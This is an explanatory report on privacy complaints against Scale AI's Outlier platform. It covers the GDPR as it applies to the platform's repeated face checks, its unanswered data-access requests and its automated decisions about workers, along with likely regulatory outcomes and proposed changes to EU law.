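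Scale AI has a stronger reason for scanning faces than Ryanair had, because people sell and rent Outlier accounts, and a face check only at sign-up misses both. That justifies some later check, but not necessarily regular scans of everyone's face.

| Method | Sold account | Rented account |
|---|---|---|
| Face check at sign-up only | Misses it | Misses it |
| Regular face checks, with a day to respond | Catches it at the next check, unless the seller still helps | Misses it if the owner cooperates |
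| Face check after a change of device or bank account | Catches many at the handover | Catches some when the renter first logs in |
| Unannounced face check during a task, with a few minutes to respond | Catches it | Catches it if the owner is away |
| Unannounced video call with a member of staff | Catches it | Catches it if the owner is away |
| Code sent to the owner's phone | Misses it if the seller passes on the code | Misses it |

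The timing of identity checks can matter more than their number. Suppose an account owner in Canada can respond within five minutes about half the time. Their chance of passing five unannounced checks, each with a five-minute deadline, is one in 32, or about 3%. The same owner could pass all 52 weekly checks in a year if each allowed a day to respond. A genuine worker is already at the computer during a task, so responding by the short deadline would usually take them only a minute or two.

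Each alternative has drawbacks. Outlier can't detect a new device without collecting information about the old one, and some honest workers will trigger a check by buying a laptop. Video calls don't need a face template, so Article 9's rule on biometric data wouldn't apply, but they take up staff time and some workers would find them more intrusive than a selfie. No identity check would catch an account owner who sits beside the person doing the work.

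Scale AI can probably justify some checks after sign-up. It would have more trouble justifying frequent scans of people whose device, payment details and work give no sign of fraud, unless its records show that those scans catch many accounts that the alternatives miss. Even if the scans were necessary, Scale AI would still need an Article 9 exception, which it lacks.

### How often honest workers would fail

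Small error rates add up when checks repeat. If each weekly check wrongly rejects 1% of genuine workers and errors are independent, a genuine worker's chance of passing all 52 checks in a year is 0.99^52, or about 59%. About 41% would therefore be wrongly rejected at least once a year. With monthly checks, the figure would be about 11%.

In practice the errors would not be independent, because a worker with an old passport photo will have the same problem next week. If 5% of workers faced a 20% chance of rejection at every check and everyone else always passed, the average error rate would still be 1%, but each worker in that 5% would be rejected about ten times a year.

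In good conditions, the best face recognition software wrongly rejects well under 1% of photo pairs that show the same person. NIST, the American standards institute, has found this in recent years by testing algorithms on visa and border photos, at settings that accept about one stranger in a million. Even at an error rate of 0.2%, weekly checks would wrongly reject about 10% of honest workers at least once a year.

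A full identity check can fail far more often than a face match alone, because the person also has to photograph a document and pass anti-fraud checks. In a 2024 study of five commercial products with almost 4,000 participants, researchers working with the US General Services Administration found that one product rejected about 10.5% of genuine people. Repeat checks that skip the document should fail less often. Neither set of tests gives a failure rate for Persona's checks on Outlier, and only Persona or Scale AI could supply one.

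Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the same study, one product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often, while the product with the 10.5% error rate showed no clear difference between groups. In NIST's 2019 study of 189 algorithms, the rate of wrong matches between strangers varied between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. The highest rates were often among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa. The rate of wrong rejections varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three.

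The smaller difference, in wrong rejections, matters more for repeat checks because those errors hurt honest workers, whereas wrong matches let impostors through. Even a small difference can add up over time. If one group's wrong rejection rate were 3% instead of 1%, about 79% of its members would be wrongly rejected at least once in a year of weekly checks. In a one-to-many search, wrong matches would also hurt honest workers, so the larger differences would become important.

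The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes these differences partly to unrepresentative training data, and adds that harm also comes from how people use the systems. A wrong rejection does a worker little harm if they can take another selfie, but a lot if Outlier suspends their account and doesn't answer their messages. Persona says a person reviews a check only when the client has set this up. Scale AI therefore strongly influences how much harm the errors cause.

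### Whether identity documents reach AI companies

noyb lists OpenAI and Anthropic as customers of Scale AI. Vorkul reports that both also use Persona to check their own users. And both are on Persona's list of suppliers that may handle personal data for its clients, along with Groqcloud, which runs AI models for other companies and is separate from xAI, the maker of Grok. It is therefore natural to ask whether workers' identity documents end up with the companies whose models they train.

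The list gives the task of all three as "Data Extraction and Analysis", which probably means using a language model to read the name and date of birth from a document. It marks them as "conditional" because their use depends on the services a client chooses, so the list alone doesn't show that any of them received an Outlier worker's document.

Amazon's cloud business is a stronger lead for tracing the images. The list describes its tasks as infrastructure and image processing, and marks it as required. Google's cloud service is also marked as required, and Google is another customer of Scale AI. But a cloud provider that stores or processes images under contract isn't free to use them for its own products, so Google's place on the list wouldn't show that its AI developers could see workers' passports.

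Even if a document did go to OpenAI, OpenAI did not necessarily train a model on it. Persona says it uses no personal data for AI training. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data by default. These are the companies' own assurances, and the contracts would be better evidence.

Scale AI should be able to answer the question about suppliers fairly easily. Under the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's authorisation before it passes personal data to another processor. If Persona was acting for Scale AI, the contract and account settings should show which suppliers Persona could use. The regulators would need the versions in force on the date of each worker's check, because Hetzscholdt's analysis indicates that the complaints rely on an earlier Persona policy.

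## Unanswered requests for personal data, and automated decisions about workers

The GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data and an account of how a company uses it, so a worker can ask Scale AI where their passport scan went. Popular AI reports that noyb says four workers made such requests and got no answer. The first wrote in December 2025, at least nine months before noyb complained.

noyb has hidden several of the other dates. According to the ChatGPT analysis that Hetzscholdt published, the workers sent follow-up messages, and had asked partly to find out whether software was making decisions about them. None got a "substantive" answer. Some may therefore have received an automatic acknowledgement. The number of requests is slightly unclear too, because Rijo lists unanswered requests among the grievances in all five complaints. Perhaps the fifth worker never sent one.

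### The duty to reply

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a company must tell anyone who asks whether it holds data about them and, if it does, give them a copy. It must also explain why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it is stored, and whether software alone makes important decisions about the person. The first copy is free, and the person doesn't have to give a reason for asking.

The company has one month to respond. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has many requests to handle, but it must explain the delay to the person within the first month. An Estonian decision published by the EDPB (2026) sets out this timetable. If Outlier received a request on 1 March, its answer would be due by 1 April, or by 1 June if it had grounds for an extension and explained the delay by 1 April.

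Even if the first worker wrote on the last day of December 2025 and Scale AI properly extended the deadline, its answer was due by 31 March 2026. noyb complained almost seven months after that date.

The claim about unanswered requests is the easiest of noyb's three to verify. A regulator needs only the worker's message and Scale AI's email or support records to check whether and when the company replied. For the trackers, it may have to reconstruct old website settings, and for the face checks, it has to decide what was necessary.

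### The defences that remain

Scale AI's privacy policy for workers uses "we" for both the company and its affiliate Smart Ecosystem, which weakens any argument that the workers should have written to Smart Ecosystem instead. Scale AI would have a better defence if a worker had used the wrong address. Under the EDPB's guidelines on access, a company that offers a proper channel for requests needn't act on one sent to an address that plainly has nothing to do with such requests. Scale AI might therefore win this point against a worker who emailed a recruiter, but not against one who used the contact details in the privacy policy.

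Doubts about identity matter more on Outlier than on most websites. AlgorithmWatch found that people were trading accounts. Someone who had rented one could request "their" data and receive the real owner's passport. The GDPR allows a company with reasonable doubts about identity to request more information, but Scale AI would have had to make that request. It could have asked workers to confirm while logged in, or used the face check it already had.

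Identity checks can also go wrong by accident. In the Estonian case, a man asked a company about his data on 6 September 2023, and they misunderstood each other the next day while the company was trying to identify him. A year later, he was still clarifying his complaint to the regulator. If something similar happened at Outlier, there should be messages that show it.

Scale AI could also refuse a request that was clearly unfounded or excessive, or withhold material that would expose other people, but it would still have to explain why to the worker within a month. Almost any defence would therefore require Scale AI to produce a message it sent, unless it can show that the request never arrived.

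### How often such requests succeed

There is no good figure for how often platform workers' access requests succeed, and Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (2025) calls for better evidence on how the GDPR works in practice. The nearest figure comes from noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check*, which found that companies had not properly answered 83.5% of the access requests it reviewed. Many of these requests went to large technology companies, which usually have automated tools for answering them.

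The requests came from noyb's own cases, and people who get their data without trouble rarely need noyb, so the figure is probably too high for requests in general. However, noyb expects people without a lawyer or the time to keep following up to do even worse.

If the 83.5% failure rate applied to four unrelated requests, all four would fail about 49% of the time, so four failures wouldn't make Scale AI look unusual by this measure. But the rate also counts incomplete replies as failures, and it would be worse for all four workers to get nothing than to get half of what they asked for.

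Some data workers have had more success with their requests. Okinyi and Oyange (2026) used GDPR requests to investigate the working conditions of content moderators at outsourcing companies in Kenya and Nigeria. The requests produced employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements that the companies had never given the workers. Both researchers belong to a moderators' union, so they have a side in the dispute, but that has little bearing on whether the requests produced these documents.

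A letter from a regulator can get a company to answer a request for personal data sooner. Estonia's data protection authority wrote to one company on 5 February 2024 about an unanswered request (Estonian DPI, 2025). The company admitted missing the deadline and said it had replied on 19 February. OpenAI also replied to a request after noyb complained in Austria, though the answer still seemed incomplete, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

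A full answer can take far longer. The Austrian authority, which has two of the Outlier complaints, took five and a half years to order YouTube to answer one request in full, according to noyb's *YouTube ordered to honour user’s right of access* (2025). Some cases end without an order. The Austrian Data Protection Authority's *Record of the closure of the proceeding following an amicable resolution* (2026) concerns one such case, in which a man complained in February 2021, a month and a day after sending his request.

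Moving a case between countries can add to the delay. According to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), the Dutch authority received a complaint about an access request to OpenAI in October 2023 and passed it to Ireland in April 2024. The Outlier complaints should avoid that step because Scale AI has no main office in the EU.

### What a full answer could reveal

An answer to a worker's data request could settle part of the argument about trackers. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can generally demand the names of the actual recipients of their data, not just categories such as "advertising partners". Scale AI would normally have to name LinkedIn if Outlier sent it a worker's data, and to name any company that received the worker's identity document.

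The copy should also include what Scale AI has written about the person, such as the "cheating" labels in the spreadsheets it left exposed in 2025. Such a label is personal data when it is listed next to someone's email address. A worker who saw the label could dispute it.

Pay records could be just as useful to workers who lose half their pay for exceeding a time limit. Suppose a 20-minute task pays $10 and a worker submits it after 19 minutes and 50 seconds, but a slow upload keeps the timer running until 20 minutes and 15 seconds. The worker is paid $5 and assumes they were too slow. If they could see both times, they could ask for the other $5.

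Laura Carrer of IrpiMedia compares Outlier's opaque system for assigning tasks to the algorithms that manage food delivery riders. A worker with an empty queue can't tell whether there is no work or the software has stopped offering it to them. If, for example, their quality score dropped on 3 May and they then got no tasks for three weeks, that would suggest the software had stopped offering them work.

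A worker who requests personal data gets only their own, so they can't check whether other people saw tasks in the same week. To find out, several workers on the same project would have to compare the answers to their requests. Scale AI also deletes most screen images after seven days, so a worker who asks for them a month after a suspension may get nothing.

### When software makes the decision

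Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

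The rule is stricter for biometric data. A contract isn't enough, and the company needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If Outlier's software suspended someone after a failed face match without human review, Scale AI would have the same problem with consent as it has with the face check itself.

Losing an account is clearly significant for someone who relies on it to pay the rent. Losing $5 on one slow task probably isn't, although 60 slow tasks would cost a worker $300. An Amsterdam court found in 2021 that the ride-hailing company Ola had made an Article 22 decision when its software deducted money from drivers' pay, so a regulator could consider Outlier's half-pay rule significant too.

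If Scale AI replies that its staff review what the software flags, that would help it only if the staff really make the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An employee who reviewed 400 flags in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each, which may be long enough to look at a screenshot but not to hear the worker's side.

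The closest precedents are cases that drivers seeking their data brought against Uber and Ola, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on in April 2023. The court found that the companies made automated decisions covered by Article 22 when they assigned rides, set prices, rated drivers, scored them for suspected fraud and deactivated accounts. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court thought their role was little more than symbolic.

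Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, had earlier described the litigation as "nothing more than subject access requests" that became huge because Uber and Ola resisted (Brave New Europe's *The legal battle for Uber drivers’ data rights*). He had an interest in making the drivers' demands sound modest, but the appeal rulings largely supported his description.

The rulings don't bind the four regulators, and Outlier's system may work differently from Uber's. Uber picks a driver for each ride. If everyone on an Outlier project sees the same batch and the first to click gets it, the software decides very little about any one worker. If the software chooses who sees the batch or who joins the project, Outlier looks much more like Uber. Scale AI could explain how the system works without revealing a client's secrets.

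### How much a company has to explain

Where Article 22 applies, the answer to an access request must include meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The Court of Justice explained this requirement in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet's software assessed her credit, and she wanted to know how the software had reached its result.

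The court said she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A list of every step wouldn't be enough, and neither would a complicated formula, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

With invented numbers, an explanation to an Outlier worker might read, "Your account lost access to this project because your average task took 26 minutes. At 22 minutes or less you would have kept it." The worker would then know what to fix or challenge, which they couldn't learn from a statement like "We use performance signals to match contributors with projects."

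The court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This suits Outlier's situation fairly well, since Scale AI has a good reason not to tell account sellers how it catches them. Scale AI could show the Austrian authority its fraud rules and give the worker a narrower explanation.

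### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The GDPR leaves a gap where software strongly influences a decision but a person makes it. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers decisions that automated systems "support" as well as those they make. Platforms must tell workers about these systems by their first working day, even if the workers don't ask.

The information has to cover what the platform monitors, why, and who receives the data. It must also include the main factors in the software's decisions, their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing to pay. A general line in a privacy policy about improving the service would fall well short of these requirements.

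| Situation | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Worker wants to know how tasks are assigned | Must usually ask, and gets an explanation of the logic if Article 22 applies | Platform must explain the main factors in advance |
| Software recommends a suspension and a person approves it | Article 22 may not apply if the person really decides | Worker can get an explanation and a human review |
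| Software suspends an account alone | Allowed in limited cases, with safeguards | A person must make the decision |
| Platform refuses to pay for a task | Depends on how automated and how serious the decision was | Platform must give written reasons |

Under the directive, a platform that suspends an account or refuses payment must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform then has two weeks to reply. The directive protects only people who work in the EU, so it does not cover the worker in India whom Outlier suspended after three days.

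These rules apply wherever a platform is based, so a San Francisco address wouldn't exempt Scale AI. They also protect self-employed people, so calling its workers contractors wouldn't exempt it either. A separate part of the directive requires countries to presume that someone is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, though the platform can try to prove otherwise.

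Scale AI could still argue that Outlier isn't legally a "digital labour platform", since such a platform must organise paid work at a customer's request. The company might say that it makes and sells data, as a publisher sells books written by freelancers. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because clients order the projects and Outlier divides them into tasks for individual workers.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive's rights for workers into national law, which was too late to affect whether Scale AI answered the earlier requests properly. A directive also binds governments rather than private companies, so if Austria, France, Italy or the Netherlands missed the deadline, workers there couldn't enforce the directive directly against Scale AI. Their courts would still have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

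Since 2022, Italy has required companies to tell certain workers about automated systems that assign or monitor their work, although a 2023 amendment limited this to fully automated systems. The rule covers some contractors whose work the company organises, but not people who are truly self-employed, so an Outlier worker might first have to argue that the company organises their work.

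## What European regulators can do, and what they did in similar cases

Scale AI is based in San Francisco, but Article 3 of the GDPR covers companies anywhere in the world that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. The law protects workers in the EU whatever their nationality, but generally not EU citizens who do the same work elsewhere. Scale AI has acknowledged monitoring workers, telling Reuters that it does so to stop fraud. Its privacy policy mentions people's right to complain to a data protection authority, according to ConductAtlas' *Right to complain to data protection authority*.

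A company covered in this way must normally appoint a representative in the EU. That gives regulators and workers someone to contact, but the representative doesn't have to pay the company's fines.

### Four regulators and possibly four answers

A company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with one regulator. Uber's main EU office is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch regulator decided a case that began with complaints from French drivers. It worked with the French regulator, the CNIL, and fined Uber €290 million in July 2024, according to JD Supra's *Navigating New CNIL Sanctions*.

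Scale AI has no such office, so each authority decides for its own country, and they may disagree. Activists complained about the face search company Clearview AI in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the UK in May 2021, as Fortune (2021) reported. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million. Austria found that the company had broken the law but didn't fine it.

The same could happen with Outlier. For example, the Dutch authority might accept some face checks under its national exception for security, while the Italian one rejects them. Scale AI could then run Outlier differently in each country or follow the strictest ruling throughout the EU. The second option may be simpler, and it could change the platform for workers in countries where nobody complained.

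The four authorities can share evidence, investigate together and ask the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on a question that affects several countries. Each can also act without waiting for the others. If a case reaches a national court, the judges can refer a point of law to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply in all four countries.

None of the four authorities appears to have announced any step in the case by early December 2026. Complainants can go to court if an authority doesn't tell them about the progress of their case within three months, which here means by 27 January 2027. An update is enough to meet that deadline, even without a decision.

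### Orders

Besides a fine, a regulator can choose one or more of these measures.

| Measure | What it could mean at Outlier |
|---|---|
| Order to answer a request | Scale AI sends a worker their data and names the companies that received it |
| Order to change a practice | Advertising trackers load only after a worker accepts them |
| Temporary or permanent ban | Scale AI stops scanning workers' faces in that country |
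| Order to erase data | Scale AI deletes face measurements that it collected unlawfully |
| Suspension of transfers | Scale AI stops sending certain data to a recipient outside the EU |
| Reprimand | Scale AI receives a formal finding against it but pays nothing |

If a regulator orders Scale AI to erase workers' data, the company may delete evidence those workers need. A worker who wants to challenge a suspension needs Scale AI to hand over the file before deleting it.

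### The size of a fine

For the breaches alleged here, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 4% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

Scale AI is privately held and doesn't publish full accounts. Press reports in 2025 put its 2024 revenue at about $870 million (roughly €800 million), which would make the maximum fine about €32 million. The actual maximum could differ, because a regulator would use revenue from the year before its decision, and Scale AI's business may have changed a good deal since Meta invested in June 2025.

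The maximum fine would be much higher if Meta's turnover counted. EU law bases the limit on the turnover of the whole economic unit, including a parent company that has decisive influence over the business. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, and 4% of that is about $6.6 billion. But regulators can presume decisive influence only when the parent owns all or nearly all of the company. Meta has a 49% stake, so regulators would have to show that it actually directs Scale AI's conduct, and there is no public evidence of that.

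This limit is based on the turnover of the whole corporate group, which people often overlook. The CNIL originally fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over its monitoring of staff. Workplace Insight's *Hefty fine for Amazon has implications for employee surveillance policy* describes the fine as 3% of the company's turnover and close to the 4% maximum, but it was a tiny fraction of the limit for the whole Amazon group.

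Each authority could fine Scale AI for the company's conduct in its own country, so four maximum fines would total about €128 million. That total is very unlikely because regulators have to keep fines proportionate, considering how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company cooperated.

### Foodinho and the couriers in Italy

The Italian regulator, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy. The 2021 fine was €2.6 million, partly because Foodinho had not told couriers specifically which data it collected, according to Willkie's *Meal delivery service fined by the Garante* (2021). A Milan court annulled that fine as disproportionate, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned the judgment in September 2023.

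According to ID Tech Wire, the second case began after a courier died in an accident in 2022 and Foodinho deactivated his account. The decision by Garante Privacy (2024) lists inspections on six days between December 2022 and July 2023, the last two after a report about the couriers' app. Members of Reversing.Works, one of noyb's partners in the Outlier complaints, had analysed the same app.

Until August 2023, Foodinho's app tracked couriers' locations even when they had closed it, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Foodinho also sent the locations to third parties without the couriers' consent, including when they were off duty. When it blocked a courier's account, it sent a standard message (Eurofound, 2024).

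In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully handling the data of more than 35,000 couriers. It also ordered the company to stop using face recognition to verify couriers and to stop sharing their locations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*. It is unclear whether Foodinho appealed.

The ban on face recognition is the part of the Foodinho decision most useful to noyb. Foodinho had a similar reason to Outlier's for checking faces, because people rent out both courier accounts and Outlier accounts. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists the employment law exception among the provisions in the decision, and that exception fits Outlier's contractors poorly.

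The two cases are less similar on data sharing. Both companies allegedly let outsiders receive information about workers, but a courier's location at home on a Sunday reveals more than the address of a task page, and the Outlier complaints concern tracking during work. A regulator could find both practices unlawful and still treat Foodinho's as much more serious.

Some of the reasoning may not apply at all, because the Garante also relied on Italian labour law, including a provision for couriers. Evidence would also be harder to collect, because the Garante can't send Italy's finance police to inspect a company in San Francisco, as it could with Foodinho. It would depend more on the workers' traffic recordings, its own tests of the website and Scale AI's written answers.

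EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, published an appeal for partners in other countries where Glovo operates. According to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, these partners could use the Italian decision without repeating the investigation. That is optimistic, since the decision doesn't bind other regulators and Glovo may use different settings elsewhere. But sharing evidence could save the four authorities in the Outlier case a lot of work, because they are all investigating the same company and largely the same website.

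### The French fine for capturing screens

On 19 December 2024 the CNIL fined a French real estate company €40,000 for excessive surveillance of its staff. The company had put software on home workers' computers to take regular screenshots and track inactivity. According to Lewis Silkin (2025), the software counted someone as inactive if they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. The company could deduct inactive time from staff's pay if they couldn't justify it or work extra time to make up for it. Two cameras at its premises also recorded staff continuously, with sound.

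Privacy Laws & Business' *France* identifies the software as Time Doctor, one of the nine monitoring products that the Northeastern University researchers later tested. The CNIL didn't name the company because it was small.

Arthur Cox (2025) gives the period of use as September 2021 to October 2022. HR Policy Global reports that the company argued in its defence that the measures had been in place for only 11 weeks and that it had told staff about the software orally. The two periods may refer to different measures. The company was fined despite both arguments, and it is unclear whether it appealed.

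According to Hogan Lovells, the CNIL considered that the regular screenshots breached data minimisation, the rule that a company may collect only the data it needs for its purpose. The decision is most relevant to Scale AI's own screen tool, which the complaints don't challenge. The CNIL could still widen its investigation of the French complaint to include screen images, and the rate of about one image a minute would be an obvious thing to ask about.

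Scale AI has better arguments than the French company had. Its workers start the tool themselves on certain projects, it has given them written notice, and it wants to catch cheating as well as measure working time. It could also cite the Amazon case, in which the CNIL accepted that a company may have a legitimate reason to monitor work in detail. But the decision on the French company makes it hard to defend screenshots simply as a way to measure paid hours. It also shows that working from home on a computer doesn't make this kind of surveillance acceptable.

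The CNIL's decisions on cookies are closer precedents for the trackers. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, both partly for placing advertising cookies without valid consent. Those companies had millions of French users, so the fines are a poor guide to what Scale AI might pay. The same principle of consent applies, though, and the CNIL can enforce the French consent rule for trackers directly.

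### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Fines against American companies can be hard to collect. Clearview AI said in 2021 that it did not operate in the EU, but regulators still fined it a total of €95.7 million. That consists of three fines of €20 million each, €30.5 million in the Netherlands, and a further €5.2 million in France for not complying with the earlier order. The fines remain largely unpaid, according to Particle.news' *Noyb Files Criminal Complaint in Austria Targeting Clearview AI*.

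American courts generally don't enforce another country's fines. A European authority can pursue money or property in Europe, but it can collect little from a company that keeps neither there. noyb therefore asked Austrian prosecutors to consider criminal charges against Clearview's executives, who could then face consequences if they travelled to Europe. noyb has filed its complaints against Scale AI only with data protection authorities.

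Scale AI has more to lose in Europe than Clearview, which collected photographs from the internet without needing any European to cooperate. Outlier needs workers to log in, prove their identity and do tasks. Those workers can also check whether the company obeys an order. If the Garante banned advertising trackers on task pages, a worker in Rome could record the browser traffic and send it to the regulator.

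Regulators can also put some pressure on Scale AI through its customers. Meta, Google and OpenAI have EU offices and deal with European regulators on other matters. Regulators can't make them pay Scale AI's fine, but can ask what workers' data they received and investigate how they used it. The advertising companies also have offices in Ireland. A customer worried about its own compliance could make its next contract conditional on Scale AI changing its practices. If an EU company owed Scale AI money, an authority might also try to claim that debt through the courts.

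This leverage is limited because Scale AI could stop recruiting in a country, as Remotasks did when it closed its Kenyan business. Scale AI would then lose people who write natural Dutch or know Italian law, and the workers would lose their income. Regulators who want to avoid that could begin with orders that would cost Scale AI little to follow, such as removing advertising trackers and answering the workers' requests.

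### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The law may change before these cases end. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and the consent rule for trackers. The Commission estimates that the proposal could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. More than 100 civil society groups called it an attempt to dismantle Europe's digital protections, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026).

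National governments agreed their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026, six days before noyb filed the complaints. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Austria, Germany and Estonia voted against it, and that Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February 2027. The Council and Parliament then have to negotiate a common text, so any detail could still change.

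#### Trackers

The Commission wanted to let people accept or refuse tracking once, for instance in their browser, and have websites respect that choice. The Council rejected this. Its text would keep the existing consent rule but exempt cookies needed to provide a service, measure audiences or keep the user's device secure, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would also exempt some cookies that measure contextual advertising or limit how often someone sees an advertisement, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Contextual advertisements depend on the page's content, not on a profile of the visitor.

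These exemptions would cover some of Scale AI's tools, perhaps including those that count visitors or find faults. They probably wouldn't cover a Facebook tracker that can link a worker's visits to a personal account. The security exemption may not cover fraud checks either, because it concerns the safety of the worker's device, while Scale AI wants to know who is using the device.

#### Face checks

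The Commission's proposed exception for identity checks would apply only if the person has sole control of the data or the means of checking it. Mondaq notes that such control becomes doubtful when an outside company stores, processes or verifies the data, as Persona does for Outlier.

Under a Council draft from May 2026, companies would also have had to prefer methods without biometrics where possible, and to choose the less intrusive of two equally effective methods (Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026)). Agence Europe reports that people would decide when and how to use their biometric data and could delete them at any time, and that the company could not be technically able to read the data in decrypted form. The October position may differ in detail, but Outlier's current system would clearly fail this draft's test.

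Scale AI could move the check to the worker's phone. This would fit the exception better but do less to stop the trade in accounts, because a seller could hand over the phone along with the password.

#### Access requests and automated decisions

This part of the proposal could help Scale AI most. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of their medical records even if they wanted it for a lawsuit. The Commission's text would let companies refuse or charge for some requests that people make for purposes other than data protection. EDRi (2026) warns that companies could also use claims of abuse to delay their answers.

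Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four earlier workplace cases, including those of the Uber and Ola drivers. It found that the rules could have made it harder for the drivers to get the information they needed. The study isn't a neutral forecast, because one of its two authors, Thomas Le Bonniec, is also involved in the Outlier complaints. Its reasoning on this point is still sound, since a driver who doesn't know how the software works can't easily explain which records to look for.

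Scale AI might argue under such a rule that the workers wanted evidence for a campaign, because DiPLab and its partners planned their research with legal action in mind. The workers could answer that data protection is meant to let people find out who received their data and whether software makes decisions about them. Even a stronger right to refuse requests wouldn't obviously excuse Scale AI for not replying.

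The Commission would also relax the rule on automated decisions. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. That might help Scale AI defend automatic fraud detection, but the company would still have to meet the stricter conditions for face data.

#### Whether new rules could affect these complaints

Regulators would normally judge what Outlier did in 2025 and 2026 under the law in force at the time. A later exemption wouldn't retroactively supply a worker's consent or excuse a failure to reply by the deadline. Scale AI might argue for a smaller fine on the principle that a person should benefit if the law later sets a lighter penalty, but it is uncertain how far that principle applies here.

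A regulator would, however, have little reason to ban future use of a tracker that had become lawful without consent by the time of its decision. The Foodinho decision came almost two years after the first inspection. At that pace, the Outlier decisions would come in late 2028, when new rules could already apply.
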